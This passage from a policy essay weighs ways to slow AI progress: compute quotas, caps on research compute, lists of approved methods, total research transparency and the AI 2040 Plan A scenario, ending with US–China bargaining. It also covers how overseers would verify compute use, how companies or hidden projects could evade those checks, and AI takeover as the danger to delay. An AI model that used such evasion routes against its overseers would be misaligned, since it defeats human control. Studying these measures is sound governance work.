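| A fifth | 22.5 months | 21.5 months | 16.5 months | 8.5 months |
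| A tenth | 45 months | 44 months | 39 months | 31 months |

The 1995 ozone adjustment took roughly fourteen months. A body that slow could manage with annual reviews only if efficiency rose 5.8 times more slowly than it does now, or about 1.4-fold a year. If automated research sped up the gains tenfold, limits on research would have to slow them tenfold just to return to today's rate, shown in the first row.

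### How a quota's size affects its drift

In Chan and colleagues' model of full automation, research labour grows with software efficiency, A, even under a fixed quota, so progress can still accelerate. If an automatic formula instead lowered the quota in inverse proportion to A, labour would stay constant. The growth rate of A would then be proportional to A^(−β), where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With their β of 1.01, each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before, so the first three would take 4.5, 9 and 18 months. After three years, efficiency would be about nine times higher. Under a fixed quota that started at the same pace, it would rise 512-fold in 17 months.

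A falling quota slows research only if research compute falls with it. A state that spent 5% of its compute on research could cut its service to customers and keep its research compute constant until the quota had fallen 20-fold. A falling quota therefore needs a separate limit on research compute.

The model also leaves out experiments, and researchers disagree about how much a compute shortage slows experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models growth in the length of task that AI can complete as proportional to growth in compute, so if compute growth halves, so does growth in task length. Taken literally, this means a quota that held compute flat would stop progress. The paper tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that models trained with more compute could do longer tasks, with roughly the same relationship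 in both families. That is limited evidence about research, since it doesn't show that researchers with less compute would find fewer new methods.

### What researchers could still do under a cap

Barnett's 2025 study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, points the other way. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from each one's original paper how many FLOP the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could do in half a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP, mostly because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware.

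Either a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

The same data show that the thresholds in MIRI's draft would do little by themselves to restrict this kind of work. None of the 36 used as much as 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft bans a single training run. Twenty-four used less than 10^22 FLOP, the level below which a run needs no permission. All 36 together used about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 0.15% of a quota of 10^27 FLOP a year.

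These totals are too low because they omit failed experiments, much of the later testing at larger scale, and the earlier work that each innovation built on. The study also leaves out post-training and companies' secret methods. But even if the true total were a hundred times higher, the 36 innovations would use only 15% of that quota.

Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continued until 2028, a typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress. But researchers under a cap would probably run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

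People did the research behind all 36 innovations. AI researchers would use up some of the quota themselves, but they would hardly be scarce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute could produce 20 million researcher-days of work a day. A cap that left the company 15% of that compute would still allow three million, give or take a factor of ten, compared with its current staff of thousands. Experiments would then be the main constraint, and the cap's effect would depend on how large they need to be, which is still unsettled.

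### A cap on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposed limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, defined as any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. In the paper's example, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Under a cap, it would move most of the research compute to customers and safety work.

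Each company would log the GPU-hours used by every job on its chips, converting hours on different kinds of chip into a common unit. People and AI systems would then classify each job. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research. An independent auditor would check the figures.

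Experts disagree about whether outsiders can reliably verify how a company uses its compute. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown and that the definition of capabilities research has many edge cases. They think additional measures could keep the error around 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% for research could be using 21%.

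Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, so they say governments should use it to set up a more durable policy.

The effect on a quota depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15% would slow research about 2.1-fold and lengthen the efficiency doubling time from 4.5 months to 9.6. With a one-month lag, the parties could then review the quota every 8.6 months instead of every 3.5. If AI did nearly all the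 research and research speed followed Chan and colleagues' exponent of 1.40, the same cut would slow research eightfold.

Because the cap limits only the share of compute that goes to research, a company that tripled its total compute every year would, after 16 months, have as much research compute as it had before the cap. A quota on total compute would prevent this, and the cap would stop the company from protecting its research by cutting the compute that serves customers.

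The AI Futures Project suggested another restriction in August 2026, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. In Ord's terms, a nine-month wait would set a legal minimum on the generation time, so progress could not speed up without limit, though the gain per generation could still grow. With quarterly reviews and a one-month lag, drift would stay within twofold if efficiency rose steadily and by less than about 4.8-fold every nine months. At today's pace, efficiency rises fourfold in that time.

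In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof also prefers adjustable limits on research compute to a complete pause, arguing that pauses don't give people the most time at the capability levels where they need it most.

### Approved methods and restricted research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research directly, because AI could still improve through better algorithms if only compute were limited. They call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. Their draft covers research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification of the agreement. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work.

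The draft also provides for a list of approved training methods. Inspectors would check that developers used only methods such as those on the list in monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A new technique in one of these runs would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

Such a list could also make a quota easier to maintain, although Scher and colleagues don't propose this use. Efficiency at monitored sites would rise only when the parties approved a new method. They could measure the method's gain before approving it, then cut every quota by the same factor on the day of approval. The list would also have to cover training data, if Epoch AI is right that better data may explain most past gains. It would not bind hidden sites, where operators would keep raising efficiency with any method they found or stole.

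Interviews and whistleblowers are useful because forbidden research currently needs skilled staff who might talk. A secret project run by AI agents would need far fewer such staff, so these checks would weaken and inspectors would have to rely more on monitoring chips. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before models can substantially automate AI research. After that, they write, governments would need to control inference as well as training, and those controls would be more invasive.

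Chan and colleagues raise another option, limiting how much AI capability may increase in a given period. On the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, better methods currently add about 0.3 units a year. If a quota held compute flat, a limit of 0.15 units a year would hold efficiency gains to about 2.4-fold a year instead of sixfold. The parties would not have to decide which research counts as dangerous. But the limit would apply only to models that companies train. Researchers could keep finding better methods and save them, so the parties would measure little drift until the limit lapsed or a state broke it.

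### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The most detailed scenario for a long slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments intervene and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the central measure as a "verified slowdown" by both countries.

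In the scenario, according to ITmedia's Japanese summary (2026), the two governments pause the development of new models in 2029 but let people keep using existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development. The consortium keeps AI at or below the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035, then holds that limit until 2039 while researchers learn to make AI reliably safe.

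Compute keeps growing in the meantime. Rodriguez and Cox describe a limit of one doubling a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that quotes the scenario at length, gives a limit of fourfold annual growth in compute and robot production. The American cap for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, which could perform about 1.6 × 10^32 FLOP a year. A quota that large would do little to slow research, so the plan depends on controlling what companies do with the compute.

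It does this through "total research transparency", which Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls the main way the governments would decide what to regulate. They would let each other see all AI research, then discuss anything that worried them and perhaps agree to ban it. Roughly, anyone could see what any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any researcher can run.

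This would remove much of the dispute over efficiency under a quota, because every party could measure efficiency from the same methods and no state would have secret ones. It would also weaken the commercial reason to race for better algorithms, since competitors would get them too. But hidden projects would learn about each improvement as well. The review's author calls the transparency a great goal "provided that covert projects can be suppressed", and is nervous about whether they can be.

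Another objection, which *Additional research for Plan A* attributes to Tom Davidson, is that the plan adds "dry tinder", meaning compute that the rules keep out of capabilities research but that companies could quickly redirect if the agreement collapsed. If chip stocks quadrupled every year, a company that left the agreement after two years could put 16 times its old compute into research. The post suggests a version of the plan that limits compute instead of algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce. A strict quota would limit compute if it covered the chips a state owns as well as those it uses.

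Strict compute limits do harm if they also hold back safety work. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares a well-managed ten-year slowdown with a "naive" one, enforced by harsh compute caps with no exemption for safety research. Its author thinks the difference between these two is larger than the difference between the naive slowdown and no slowdown. This is a personal judgement, but a quota could avoid the problem with a separate allowance for safety research.

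The scenario also describes an alternative called Plan S, a nearly complete pause in which all major nations ban AI research. Such research would become as taboo as human cloning, and progress would be at least ten times slower. At that pace and with a one-month lag, a quota would need review only every 44 months. The review's author expects slowing progress this much to require fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance. Plan S would also reduce economic growth and slow some promising safety research.

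### Whether the leading powers would accept a slowdown

Support inside the AI industry for slowing research is broad but vague. In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees ask for tools to slow automated research but, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, do not call for a pause. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

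Their comments show little agreement beyond that. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. The letter is therefore evidence of support for preparing to slow down, but not for any particular cap. Fist and colleagues remain unsure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

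The main political objection in the United States to slowing research is that China would catch up. Parrack argues that the country can accept slower research because its real advantage is in compute, where it leads China about nine to one, while its research lead is only a few months. If a dollar of American compute speeds up research as much as he estimates, the leading companies could match China's pace with part of their chips and use the rest for safety and security. Even if China put half of its compute into research, the United States could match that and still have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI.

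He adds that slowing down may reduce overall speed only a little. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A slower pace would also give American companies time to protect their models and methods from theft. Without that protection, China could erase the lead overnight. The AI Futures Project argues that slower progress in the United States would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

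Parrack notes that the argument could fail if China pooled its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls stopped working. Barnett's study raises another doubt, because it suggests that rival states already have enough hardware for current algorithmic research. If so, a ninefold lead in chips might give the United States little advantage in finding new methods, although it would still be able to run far more AI.

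Under an international quota, the United States and China would have to negotiate over that lead. China would have little reason to accept quotas in proportion to present compute, which would preserve the nine-to-one ratio. The United States would probably refuse equal quotas, because it would lose its lead. They might more easily accept equal limits on research compute alone, with no limit on compute for other uses. The United States would keep its advantage in using AI, and China would gain parity in research compute. But this would work only if inspectors could tell research from other uses of the same chips.
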